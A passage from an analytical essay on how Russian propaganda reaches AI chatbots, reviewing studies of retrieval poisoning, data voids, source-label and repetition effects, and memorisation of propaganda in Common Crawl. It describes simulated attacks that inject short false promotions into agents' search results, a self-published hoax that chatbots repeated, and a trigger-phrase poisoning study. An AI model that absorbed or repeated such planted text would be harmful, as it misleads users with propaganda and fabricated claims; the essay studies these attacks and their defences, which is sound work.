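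These effects are averages. The better retrieval methods helped much more with ordinary web questions than with questions that required facts from several documents. The researchers also tailored each false passage closely to its question, but the foundation can't know how a stranger will phrase a question. Still, anyone repeating its story will use many of its words.

### Copies and witnesses

The name of a source can affect which answer a model favours. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models two conflicting versions of a fact about an invented person, place or organisation. They labelled each version with a made-up source and measured how much the label changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

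This seems to contradict Zhang's statement to 404 Media that models treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website "almost the same". The results may differ because Schuster and colleagues put a clear source label on each version and made everything else equally plausible, so the model had little besides the source to go on. In an ordinary search, the web address may be the only sign of the source, and there may be no rival version to compare.

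Repetition also weakened the preference for official sources. When the researchers included the social media version twice, every model shifted towards it and away from the government's version. The shift averaged about 34 points when two different users posted it and 30 points when the same user posted it twice. But when the researchers named both users above a single copy of the text, the average shift was only about 6 points. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it, whereas someone weighing evidence should give more weight to a second witness than to the same witness repeating a claim.

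Telling the models to ignore repetition usually didn't fully restore their original preferences. Retraining worked better. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, it reduced the effect of repetition on a small Google model by up to 79.2%.

This suggests that copies on linked sites could help the foundation's stories even if every copy named the same source. The foundation's official-sounding name could help too, although the researchers didn't test fake human rights groups. Their models had to choose between two short answers without reasoning step by step. A chatbot that can explain that its sources disagree might do better.

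### Thirteen words on a public page

The Cornell Tech study, first released in May 2026, traced false text from search results to finished reports. Zhang and colleagues gave three open-source research agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a cable contract, finding a dating app or choosing an investment. All three agents used Google results and GPT-4o-mini, an older, small OpenAI model.

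The agents relied heavily on pages that ordinary users can write on, such as Reddit threads. These pages made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved, and the same ones appeared repeatedly. One agent found the same YouTube video for 11 different questions about comparing products. So rephrasing a question or running many searches didn't guarantee different sources.

The researchers then simulated an attack. They intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business, without changing anything on the live web. An agent could mention the invention only if its search had returned the altered page, so the overall success rate is a product of two probabilities:

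P(mention) = P(page returned) × P(mention, if returned)

| Agent | Page returned | Mentioned, if returned | Mentioned overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The 38% to 51% range that the researchers highlight is the middle column, which counts only cases in which the page came up. The overall rates are still high for 13 words of false text. The agents also picked up false text when it was surrounded by much more true text. When they received entire Reddit threads, in which a longer false passage typically made up less than 4% of the retrieved text, they mentioned the invention in 30% to 53% of the cases in which the thread came up.

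OmniThink did best, probably because it selects passages by similarity and sometimes dropped the added text. This kind of matching favours a propagandist's page when the question uses the propagandist's wording, but it can also exclude text that doesn't fit the question well.

When the altered page came up, the agents recommended an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of cases and an invented cryptocurrency investment in 0% to 30%. The researchers suspect that models are more cautious about unknown cryptocurrencies. If so, models might also be less likely to repeat lurid accusations against a president than restaurant tips, but the study included no political claims.

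After moderators of medical supplement forums reported similar manipulation on their pages, the researchers ran another simulation with 460 questions about supplements. In 10% of its reports, one agent recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

The study also shows why counting links can mislead. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it came up but mentioned the invented product only about half the time. Similarly, an answer in the Demos study could link to the foundation without repeating its claim.

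The simulated attackers had a large advantage over the foundation because they added text to pages that search engines already ranked highly. The foundation publishes mostly on its own site and linked sites, so it can't count on its pages being returned 60% of the time, except perhaps for questions that hardly anyone else has written about.

### Can a filter catch it?

The simplest of several defences that Zhang and colleagues tried was to block eight sites with user-written content, including Reddit and Wikipedia. This stops text planted on those sites. The average quality score of one agent's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale, and its sources became slightly less varied. The researchers warn that the quality and variety scores may miss much of what a report loses without first-hand experience. That concern is fair for Reddit but applies much less to blocking a site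 that publishes invented crimes.

They also tried to detect the added text by how predictable its wording was. An older kind of attack uses garbled strings of words, which stand out. The text in this study was smoother than what people normally write on forums, so a filter for odd-looking passages would have removed genuine comments and kept the false ones. The three detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

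Checking the finished reports didn't work either. A manipulated report differed from the clean report on the same question by only a sentence or two, so the two were more alike than two clean reports were on different questions about the same topic.

Another option is for a second model to judge every retrieved page. The researchers calculated that this would require 33% to 61% more model calls, but they didn't measure how many false passages it would catch. The more recent *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for defences against pages written to mislead AI search, also found existing safeguards largely ineffective. But a simple new defence substantially reduced the success of misinformation, with little harm to the answers' usefulness.

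### Commercial chatbots

None of these experiments tested a commercial chatbot from end to end. The companies don't publish how they rank pages, which sites they exclude or how they choose passages. Zhang and colleagues could intercept search results only in open-source agents. To test closed-source agents, they would have had to put false text on the live web, which they considered unethical.

They could still compare what two commercial research agents cited for the same 176 questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research cited user-written pages in 623 of its 5,157 citations (12.1%), and OpenAI's Deep Research did so in 3 of 748 (0.4%). OpenAI's system may search differently, discard such pages after finding them, or read them without citing them. The gap is too large to assume that a laboratory result applies equally to every company's product.

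Companies may also differ in how they treat sanctioned sites, but none mentioned removing r-FBI's pages from search results in the replies reported by Nilsson-Julien and InternetUA. Unlike outside researchers, the companies could run the Demos study's questions with and without the foundation's pages and all known copies in the search results, and see how many answers change.

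## Why do false stories that few others cover get through?

In most of the retrieval experiments, true pages were available as well as the false one. For some of the foundation's stories, a search may find no true pages. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, named this kind of gap a "data void" in 2018.

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes a search for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Google and Bing each showed result counts in the tens of thousands, but the first page was mostly weather, property and directory sites that automatically generate a page for every US town. Anyone who made a website about the town and did a little search engine optimisation could probably have got it onto that first page, and fewer than 3% of Bing searches lead to a second page.

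Such a gap is harmless until people start searching. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town that almost nobody had looked up before. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had pushed a false claim that he belonged to Antifa, the militant anti-fascist movement, onto the first page of search results. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim with the words "According to Far-Right Media", but search engines cut off the attribution.

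In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalls that search engines of the time never warned users when there was too little information. Their designers wanted them to return something for every query. A chatbot with web search can have the same weakness, and it can be harder to notice. Someone who looked up Harrold-Oklaunion could see from the list of weather pages that there was little to find, but a chatbot can write equally fluent paragraphs from five poor pages or five good ones.

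### Nobody reports what didn't happen

An invented story creates a data void almost automatically, because reporters cover real events, such as a strike on a power station, and have no reason to write about something that didn't happen. The only people who write about the false story that Ukrainian shops sold human meat are those who made it up, those who copied or believed it, and perhaps a fact-checker.

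Fact-checkers can't cover everything, and sometimes they have good reason to leave a story alone. Golebiewski and boyd warn that even a headline denying a rumour can help spread it. Ignoring an obscure lie may well be the right choice for a newspaper's readers, but it leaves little else on the subject for a chatbot to find.

A lack of coverage by reliable outlets is also evidence that a story is false. If Ukrainian shops had sold soldiers' remains, every large news organisation would have covered it, so a search that finds only the foundation's story and copies of it is reason for suspicion. A model would have to notice that coverage is missing, but its input contains only the pages the search found. Missing coverage is also weaker evidence against smaller claims, because reliable outlets miss many true stories, such as one about a dishonest official in a provincial town.

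### Five passages and one fact-check

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of coverage. Suppose a chatbot's search picks five passages for it to read, at random, from all the pages that match the question. Real search engines rank pages, so the example shows only the direction of each effect.

One user asks about Russian strikes on power stations. The web has 400 reliable pages about them and 20 misleading ones from a group of linked propaganda sites. Another user asks about Zelenskyy's cryptocurrency mining farms, and the only matching pages are eight from those sites. With *r* reliable pages and *f* false ones, the average number of false passages among the five is 5*f* / (*f* + *r*).

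| Pages on the subject | False passages, on average | Chance of at least one reliable passage |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes: 400 reliable, 20 false | 0.2 | almost 100% |
| Mining farms: 0 reliable, 8 false | 5 | 0% |
| Mining farms, after one fact-check: 1 reliable, 8 false | 4.4 | 56% |
| Mining farms, after eight more copies: 1 reliable, 16 false | 4.7 | 29% |

Without a fact-check, the chatbot can't find a correction however many pages it reads. A single fact-check raises the chance of finding one from zero to 56%, while one more report about the strikes would change almost nothing. A real fact-check would probably do better than 56%, because it usually appears on a site with a better reputation. The last row shows that propagandists benefit from publishing more copies, which can push the correction out of the five passages.

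Even when the fact-check is retrieved, false passages outnumber it four to one. That is a problem if the model is swayed by repetition, as the models in Schuster and colleagues' experiments were. But a good fact-check also explains where the story came from, which gives the model a reason to discount the four false passages together.

### The South Dakota hot-dog championship

In February 2026, as a test, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a false article about himself for his personal website. The article, "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs", ranked him first, citing the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini, the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking, according to his account in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026). Anthropic's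 Claude didn't repeat it.

Schneier's title is misleading, because companies could not have trained new models on the article in a day. The chatbots almost certainly found it by searching. Some answers said the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. Nobody else had written about the contest, so no other source contradicted him.

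After other people wrote about Germain's article, Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* repeated the test. Google answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first made up a hypothetical ranking of well-known technology reporters. When Gizmodo asked for real information, ChatGPT said Germain's title was fake and linked to his article and several follow-ups. The new coverage probably helped, although the companies may also have intervened by hand.

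More coverage didn't always correct the AI answers, though. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page that named her the winner of a later contest, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that this was mainly because other pages had by then repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. During the same interview, the presenter searched for the best traffic police at hula-hooping, another of Germain's inventions. Google's AI Overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who used hoops to direct traffic.

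The foundation's stories should be easier to reject than Germain's, because no newspaper would have covered his contest even if it had been real.

### Thirteen questions from Manchester and Bern

NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of answers. It blamed LLM grooming, the bulk publication of material for language models to absorb in training or find by search. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found much lower rates and favoured data voids as the explanation for why chatbots cite the network.

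On 22 April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, from Manchester in Britain and Bern in Switzerland. They used the public websites and let each chatbot decide whether to search. They asked each chatbot every question four times in each city, collecting 416 answers. They asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources, then checked whether each answer confirmed the false claim and whether it cited a Pravda site.

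Three of the questions were about broad claims that news outlets had thoroughly debunked, such as the claim that American laboratories are developing biological weapons in Ukraine. Five were about narrow claims that the researchers had found only in Pravda stories, like the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 such laboratories in Armenia. The other five came from NewsGuard, including one about whether Zelenskyy had spent Western military aid on a mountain retreat that Hitler used to visit.

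Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The citations depended heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, thoroughly debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They appeared only for obscure claims, where the chatbots had little else to cite. The researchers also note that the network republishes pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They would expect an operation trying to exploit gaps in coverage to concentrate on obscure topics.

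Most of the answers that cited Pravda rejected the claim, but they often gave little warning about the source. Alyukov and colleagues found 30 such answers. Ten presented the matter as conflicting reports, and only one said outright that the Pravda site was known for disinformation.

### What voids explain in that study

The evidence connecting voids to citations is suggestive but limited, because all 34 citations of Pravda came from five questions, and only one chatbot cited it for each question. Copilot cited it in all eight of its answers to each of three questions, and Grok-2 in six of its eight answers to another. Repeating a question mostly produced the same result, so the 34 citations are closer to five independent observations.

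Sparse coverage elsewhere was also not enough by itself to produce a citation. ChatGPT and Gemini got the same obscure questions and never cited Pravda. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 citations, so something about how it searches or chooses sources must also matter.

The false answers are harder to blame on Pravda's pages, because only four of the 21 used a Pravda link as support. The percentages for each chatbot imply that Gemini, which cited no Pravda sites, gave 14 of the false answers and ChatGPT gave three. Gemini may have read other unreliable pages, used pages that it didn't list, learned the claims in training, or guessed. Guessing is plausible because Gemini's answers to the same question contradicted each other 17% of the time on average, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots. The researchers say they can't rule out made-up answers, but they think voids are the more likely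 cause.

Counting citations is also a poor way to detect grooming through training, since a model can repeat what it learned in training without citing anything. The study is therefore better evidence against widespread grooming through search than against grooming through training, although the low rate of false answers is evidence against both.

The researchers conclude that ordinary users are unlikely to encounter this propaganda. A user has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic, and the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail. But manipulators can prompt people to ask such questions. Golebiewski and boyd describe manipulators who build websites around an unusual phrase and then encourage people to search for it, for example by mentioning it on talk radio. A Storm-1516 video can also prompt people to ask about a false story.

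### Claude, Mistral and the village of Volnoye

In an audit published on 12 October 2026, GDI tested voids directly by asking models only about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover or ignore. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of them, and Mistral Large in 71%.

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. According to GDI, it had not, so mainstream outlets hadn't reported a takeover, but Russian state-aligned sites had. In one answer, Mistral replied that Russia had taken the village, citing the Russian defence ministry without a warning. Claude also reported the ministry's claim, but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation. It listed the Institute for the Study of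 War, an American research group that tracks the front line, among the sources that hadn't confirmed it.

Claude's answer took into account that other sources hadn't reported the claim, as a careful reader would. But it still repeated the claim, so it counts toward the 70% under GDI's definition. The audit's more detailed results separate answers like this from the bad ones. The counts below are calculated from GDI's rounded percentages, so they may be off by one or two.

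| What the answer did | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim, but flagged or contradicted it | 54 (42%) | 18 (14%) |
| Repeated the claim without judging it | 11 (9%) | 29 (23%) |
| Presented the claim as true | 25 (20%) | 44 (34%) |
| Repeated the claim in any way | 90 (70%) | 91 (71%) |

Mistral repeated claims without a warning or rebuttal in 57% of its answers, about twice Claude's 28%, although the two models look equally bad in the last row. A model can evidently handle false stories that few others cover much better than Mistral did, though Claude still presented one claim in five as true.

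Mistral was also inconsistent when the researchers asked it about Volnoye eight times. Its answers ranged from reporting no evidence that Russia had taken the village to stating as fact that it had. If they asked every question eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions, so a different choice of topics could have changed the results considerably.

The audit also found that counting links can miss sources. Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to read its answers to work out which sources it had used. Other studies that count links, including those by Demos and by Alyukov and colleagues, could have the same problem.

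### How 5%, 16.6% and 70% can all be right

The three headline figures come from different questions and count different things.

| Study | What it asked about | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | A mix of well-known and obscure false claims | Answers that confirmed the claim | 5% |
| Demos | 50 stories from the foundation's articles | Answers that endorsed the claim, repeated it uncritically or treated it as legitimate debate | 16.6% |
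| GDI | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | Answers that repeated the claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |

The results depend heavily on the definition used. If GDI had counted only answers that presented the claim as true, its results would have been 20% and 34%. If Alyukov and colleagues had also counted the ten answers that treated Pravda as one side among conflicting reports, their figure would have risen from 5% to about 7.5%.

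The mix of questions matters as well. Suppose a chatbot presents a false claim as true in 34% of answers about voids, as Mistral Large did, and in 1% of answers about well-covered subjects, which is an invented figure. If a share *v* of the questions concern voids, its overall failure rate is:

rate = 34% × *v* + 1% × (1 − *v*)

A test with only voids would give 34%, an even mix 17.5%, and a test with one void in ten questions about 4%. The same chatbot could therefore look dangerous or fairly safe depending on the mix of questions.

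This can't account for the whole gap. Obscure claims made up well over a tenth of Alyukov and colleagues' questions, and the studies used different sets of models in different years. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in both studies, confirmed false claims in 13.5% of its answers to them, not far below the 16.6% Demos found for its five models combined.

It would help to know how many of Demos' 50 stories have little reliable coverage. The researchers could count the reliable pages that a search finds for each story in English, German and French, then check whether the models did worse on the stories with the fewest. They would need to do this separately for each language, because a fact-check may exist in only one.

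None of the three figures shows how often the public gets such answers, because that depends on how often people ask about voids. The AI companies have the best data on this, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregated figures on how people use their chatbots.

### Finding a void or making one

Manipulators can exploit an existing void or create a new one, according to the 2019 version of Golebiewski and boyd's report. After the Sutherland Springs shooting, manipulators filled an existing void before reporters could. To create a void, they can invent a term, publish their own pages about it and then try to get journalists and the public to use it.

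An invented person can have the same effect as an invented term. After a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media claimed the attack had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot who was training Ukrainian forces. The Danish military said it had no such F-16 instructor. Sadeghi writes that the only Jepp Hansen previously mentioned online was an obscure 19th-century Danish American. Several chatbots repeated the story as fact. She considers it a textbook case of bad actors exploiting a void. But whoever made up the pilot had to name him anyway, and may never have thought about search engines or chatbots.

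Grooming and data voids can both be true of the same page, although Alyukov and colleagues present them as competing explanations. Someone may publish a page to influence chatbots (grooming), and the page may then get into an answer because little else covers the subject (a data void). Germain wrote his hot-dog article to fool chatbots, and it worked because nobody else had written about the subject.

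The pattern in their results would also appear if someone had successfully published propaganda for chatbots to find. Such propaganda would mostly fail on subjects with plenty of reliable coverage and do better on obscure ones, but so would the same pages written for human readers with no thought of AI. The Pravda network's habit of republishing everything doesn't rule out an attempt to exploit gaps in reliable coverage, because covering every subject may be easier for an automated operation than working out where the gaps are. To find out whether anyone was targeting AI systems, researchers need evidence about the publishers, such as their internal plans and how they built their pages.

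## Was the propaganda planted for AI systems to find?

Demos claims that the foundation's pages reached the models' answers, that their design helps machines find and use them, and that somebody chose the design for that purpose. The citations are good evidence that the pages reached the answers. Establishing the purpose takes much more evidence, because someone who only wanted to deceive human readers could have built almost the same pages.

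In the Demos study, Miller and colleagues define RAG poisoning as "the deliberate manipulation of online information" to make AI models amplify false or misleading narratives. A false article that wasn't published to influence AI models can do just as much harm if a chatbot finds it, but it isn't poisoning by this definition.

### The audit of the foundation's pages

Besides questioning the models, the researchers audited the operation's web pages. Miller writes that they found the pages "systematically configured for machine retrieval". 98% of the pages gave AI crawlers, which are programs that copy web text for AI companies, permission for "unlimited text extraction". The articles contained many statistics, few hedges and invented chains of attribution. The 437 links in the models' answers led to a set of connected sites that made one source look like many, a practice Demos calls synthetic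 laundering.

One of the researchers told Nilsson-Julien that the Russians had surrounded the documents with "hundreds of little technical details", and that this was why AI mistook the foundation for a real human rights group. Neither she nor Miller lists these details or gives the number of pages in the audit.

Each signal could plausibly help a page get into an answer. A search system can only use text that it can copy, so a site that allows long extracts gives it more text to use. Figures, names and dates make a passage match specific questions, and they give the model concrete details to repeat. An article claiming that "31 mining farms" drained the grid (an invented example) is easier to turn into an answer than one that complains vaguely about corruption.

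A careful model will probably mention that a story's only witness is anonymous if the article includes that fact, but it has no doubts to pass on if the article leaves them out. A claim attributed to a former official who told investigators what a colleague had seen looks like sourced reporting, and a model can't contact the official to check it. Copies on linked sites make a search more likely to find the story, and models tend to give more weight to repeated claims.

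### A default setting

The 98% figure is Demos' most striking number but its weakest evidence. The blog flyingpenguin identifies the setting behind it as max-snippet:-1 and says Demos treats this as a strong signal of deliberate targeting. The max-snippet instruction, which is in a page's code and invisible to readers, tells search engines how many characters of the page's text they may show in their results. A value of 0 allows none, and -1 means no limit.

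A page without a max-snippet instruction has no limit either. According to *Robots meta*, Google's guide to these instructions, Google then chooses the snippet length itself. So for most sites, adding max-snippet:-1 gives Google no new permission.

There was one exception, which explains why the setting became so common. In 2019, a French law implementing new European copyright rules meant that some publishers had to opt in to keep their extracts in Google's results. Yoast, which makes a popular add-on for the website software WordPress, expected other European countries to follow. It therefore added max-snippet:-1 to every page of its users' sites, except pages with existing instructions for search engines to stay away or show no text, as it explained in *Robots meta changes for Google*. That was three years before ChatGPT came out. Yoast's technical documentation still lists the setting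 as the default, and a support reply in Rank Math's *Advanced Robots Meta Values* gives the same default for a rival add-on.

Ordinary pages support this. The page for ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of how AI models answer election questions, contains max-snippet:-1 in its code. So does the page for *El SEO ya tiene sucesor y tu chatbot es el objetivo* (2026), a post about the Demos study on the Spanish marketing blog TIC's en la Web. The code also appears on the page for *Russia's AI Blueprint Exposes an Authoritarian Playbook* (Siskind, 2026), an article warning about Russian plans to manipulate AI, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank.

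flyingpenguin also reports finding the setting on Demos' own release page and on the Euronews article that launched the study. The code of the French version, Euronews' *Des chatbots d'IA reprennent une propagande russe issue d'un média sanctionné* (2026), confirms this for Euronews. It limits video previews to five seconds, whereas Yoast's default sets no limit, so somebody at Euronews seems to have configured the instructions by hand and still left the text unlimited. GDI, by contrast, has no such instruction at all on the web page for its October audit, which gives Google the same freedom.

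These few pages show that respectable organisations routinely use the setting, though not how common it is across the web. The objection doesn't depend on the foundation's site running on WordPress, which flyingpenguin doesn't show.

Demos could reply that the setting now affects AI as well as search results. PPC Land's *Google adds AI Mode to robots meta tag documentation* (2025) reports that Google's rules on extracts now also cover its AI search products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. A publisher can therefore forbid extracts to prevent a page's text from being used as a direct input to those answers. Such a restriction may suggest that the publisher wants to keep its text out of AI answers, but the lack of one isn't evidence that it wants the text included. The instruction is also aimed mainly at search engines. Site owners usually use a separate file, robots.txt, to set what crawlers from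 companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may copy.

### How much can 98% tell us?

A signal is evidence of a purpose only if it is more common among sites that have the purpose than among sites that don't. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds after seeing the signal = odds before × P(signal | built for AI) / P(signal | not built for AI)

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the foundation built its site for AI, and assumes that every site built for AI would allow unlimited extraction. If 90% of other sites also allow it, finding the setting on the foundation's site raises that probability to only 53%. If 10% of other sites allow it, the probability rises to 91%. Both percentages for other sites are invented, and Demos would need to measure the real one. A site's software usually applies the setting to every page at once, so finding it on a thousand pages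 is not much better evidence than finding it on one.

Easy access can still help propaganda reach chatbots. FDD (2026) notes that reliable outlets in democratic countries usually have paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are freely available. But newspapers restrict copying because they sell their articles, whereas propagandists want as many readers as possible and have no reason to charge them. The foundation that published the propaganda would therefore probably have left its pages open even if chatbots had never existed.

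### Statistics, confidence and copies

The writing style is better evidence that the pages suit machines, but people also write this way to persuade other people. Journalists use figures and named sources, and propagandists imitate journalists. Unlike a default setting, the invented attributions show that somebody meant to deceive, but they don't show who the target was. The 2025 video about landmines also had a false chain of attribution, and its makers spread it to people on social media.

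Another Russian campaign built fake authority without any visible plan to reach chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. The institute's website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 of its articles and found that the operation had copied 34 from elsewhere and credited some to the wrong author. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

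The operators used ChatGPT to write posts and comments for Substack, LinkedIn, Telegram and other platforms, where people would see them. OpenAI mentions no attempt to get the institute's pages into chatbot answers. The operators may also have wanted this, but OpenAI's account makes sense without it.

Synthetic laundering is the most informative of Demos' findings, because most real human rights groups don't spread their reports over networks of fake news sites. It is also likely to work on AI systems. But the number of links is a poor measure of the network's size, because the 437 links are different addresses and dozens could belong to one site. A breakdown by site would show how many sites the models drew on.

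Propagandists were already building networks of sites before chatbots became popular. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* cites a 2023 study of pro-Kremlin attempts to influence search engines. Sites had linked to one another to boost outlets such as the Strategic Culture Foundation, and this worked best for conspiratorial searches with little reliable coverage. Repeating a claim across several apparent sources can also convince human readers. Lawfare published an argument that propaganda outlets tune their pages for search engines "often with the primary purpose" of infecting AI models, but the tuning would look much the same if the operators only wanted people to find the pages.

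### Comparing the foundation with ordinary sites

Demos would need to run the same audit on sites that have no reason to target AI. Small, genuine human rights groups would be a good choice because the foundation imitates them, and so would Western conspiracy sites, because they tell similar stories in a similar tone. The people counting hedges and statistics should not know which site each text comes from.

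Researchers could also compare the foundation's articles from before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because it was already publishing by then. If the articles began to pack in more figures and drop their hedges in 2023 or later, that would suggest a new audience, although a change of staff could have the same effect. If they were always written this way, chatbots can't be the original reason for the style. Web archives keep old copies of many pages, so researchers could also check when max-snippet:-1 first appeared.

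Some features would be much harder to explain innocently, such as text hidden from human visitors but visible to crawlers, instructions addressed to language models, or a robots.txt file that blocks most crawlers but allows those from AI companies. If the "hundreds of little technical details" include any such features, Demos has stronger evidence than its headline figure.

Researchers could test whether the signals work. They could put the foundation's articles in a private collection, alongside versions with the statistics removed, hedges added or the attributions deleted, and ask a chatbot the same questions about each version. Any change in how often the chatbot found or endorsed the stories would come from the edits. This would test Demos' claim that the technical details explain why models trust the foundation. The trust could instead be due to the foundation's name and its description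 of itself as an NGO.

### Retrieval or memory?

If the stories came from the models' training data, as flyingpenguin suggests they may have, "RAG poisoning" would be the wrong name, since Miller distinguishes it from attacking a model's training data. But that wouldn't show whether anyone planted the stories for AI systems to find, because training data could include both stories planted for AI companies to collect and articles written for people.

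The 437 links make it likely that at least some of the answers came from retrieval, but they don't show how much memory contributed. Turning search off would help separate the two, as would using stories too recent for the training data, and combining these checks would give an estimate of both effects. The table uses invented percentages of answers that endorse a false story to show what the results might look like.

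| | Story in time for the training data | Story too recent for the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Search off | 7% | 4% |
| Search on | 18% | 15% |

With search off, the model has no access to a recent story, so the 4% in that cell must come from guessing or from the wording of the question. Memory would then add 3 percentage points (7% − 4%), and retrieval 11 points (15% − 4%). The older and newer stories would have to be about equally plausible and well covered, because otherwise the differences could come from the stories themselves. Even without a new test, the publication dates of the ten articles that Demos used would help, but neither Miller nor Nilsson-Julien gives them.

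Another approach is to leave search on but remove the suspicious sites. GDI tried this with Claude, using a list of 191 sites. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers when they weren't removed, and for only one when they were. Yet Claude agreed with the false or contested claim about as often either way, in 10 and 13 of the 34 answers.

This looks like evidence for memory, but Claude may have found the same claims on sites that weren't on the list. Some of GDI's questions were about events in the summer of 2026, which were probably too recent for Claude to have learned about in training. The sample is also small. If the answers are independent, the margin of error on the nine-point difference is about 22 points either way, so the list could have helped or hurt considerably without the test detecting it.

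### Propaganda in Common Crawl

The best evidence that models can memorise Russian propaganda comes from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington. In an April 2026 audit, DFRLab searched the web archive Common Crawl for propaganda and then tested whether a model could reproduce any of it.

DFRLab attributes the rapid growth in archived pages from the Pravda network partly to how the network sets up its sites. Its robots.txt file specifies which pages crawlers may visit, and its sitemap lists the addresses of its articles, so a crawler can collect them without following links from page to page. This helps crawlers, but as evidence of purpose it has the same weakness as max-snippet:-1, because ordinary news sites also use sitemaps to help search engines find their articles.

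The 40,000 or so English-language Pravda pages are also a tiny part of the archive. Each monthly release contains about two billion items, so even if all the Pravda pages were in a single release, they would make up one item in 50,000. DFRLab thinks the pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That could happen on obscure subjects, where the pages might make up most of a model's training text about a particular village or official.

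To support its concern about small amounts of text, DFRLab cites a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. But the models in that study learned to write gibberish when a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. Getting a model to repeat a political story as fact when other texts contradict it is a different and probably harder task.

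DFRLab's memory test used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. A base model hasn't had the training that turns it into a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could write the rest.

| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 about supposed US-Ukrainian biological laboratories | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost the whole text, nearly word for word |
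| "Reliable Russian News", a site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing that the researchers could find |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Empty pages in the researchers' spot checks | Nothing that they could find |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release about an Iraq War documentary | Readable text | Almost the whole text |
| The Pravda network | About 40,000 English-language pages by November 2025 | Not testable, because most were too recent for the model |

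Getting into the archive isn't enough. Meta filters its training data and removes duplicates, which may be why the Doppelgänger pages left no trace. RT's article may have survived because RT is a large, widely copied outlet. Glassbridge's articles failed because its pages load their text with a script that runs in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl's program doesn't run scripts. DFRLab concludes that the success of such efforts varies greatly, often by chance.

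A model that can finish an RT article from its first sentence may still call the story false when someone asks about it. A model can also repeat a claim as true without having memorised any article word for word, because it can learn the claim from many sources.

DFRLab didn't look for the foundation's pages, and Llama wasn't one of the models in the Demos study. But both gaps would be easy to fill. Anyone can search Common Crawl for the foundation's web address. Mistral has also published the base model behind Mistral Small 3.2, so researchers could give that model the opening sentence of the cryptocurrency article and see whether it continues with the foundation's text.

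### What other Russian operators wanted

What an operation's members said and wrote is better evidence of its aims than the design of its pages. Some Russian operators have openly said they want to influence AI.

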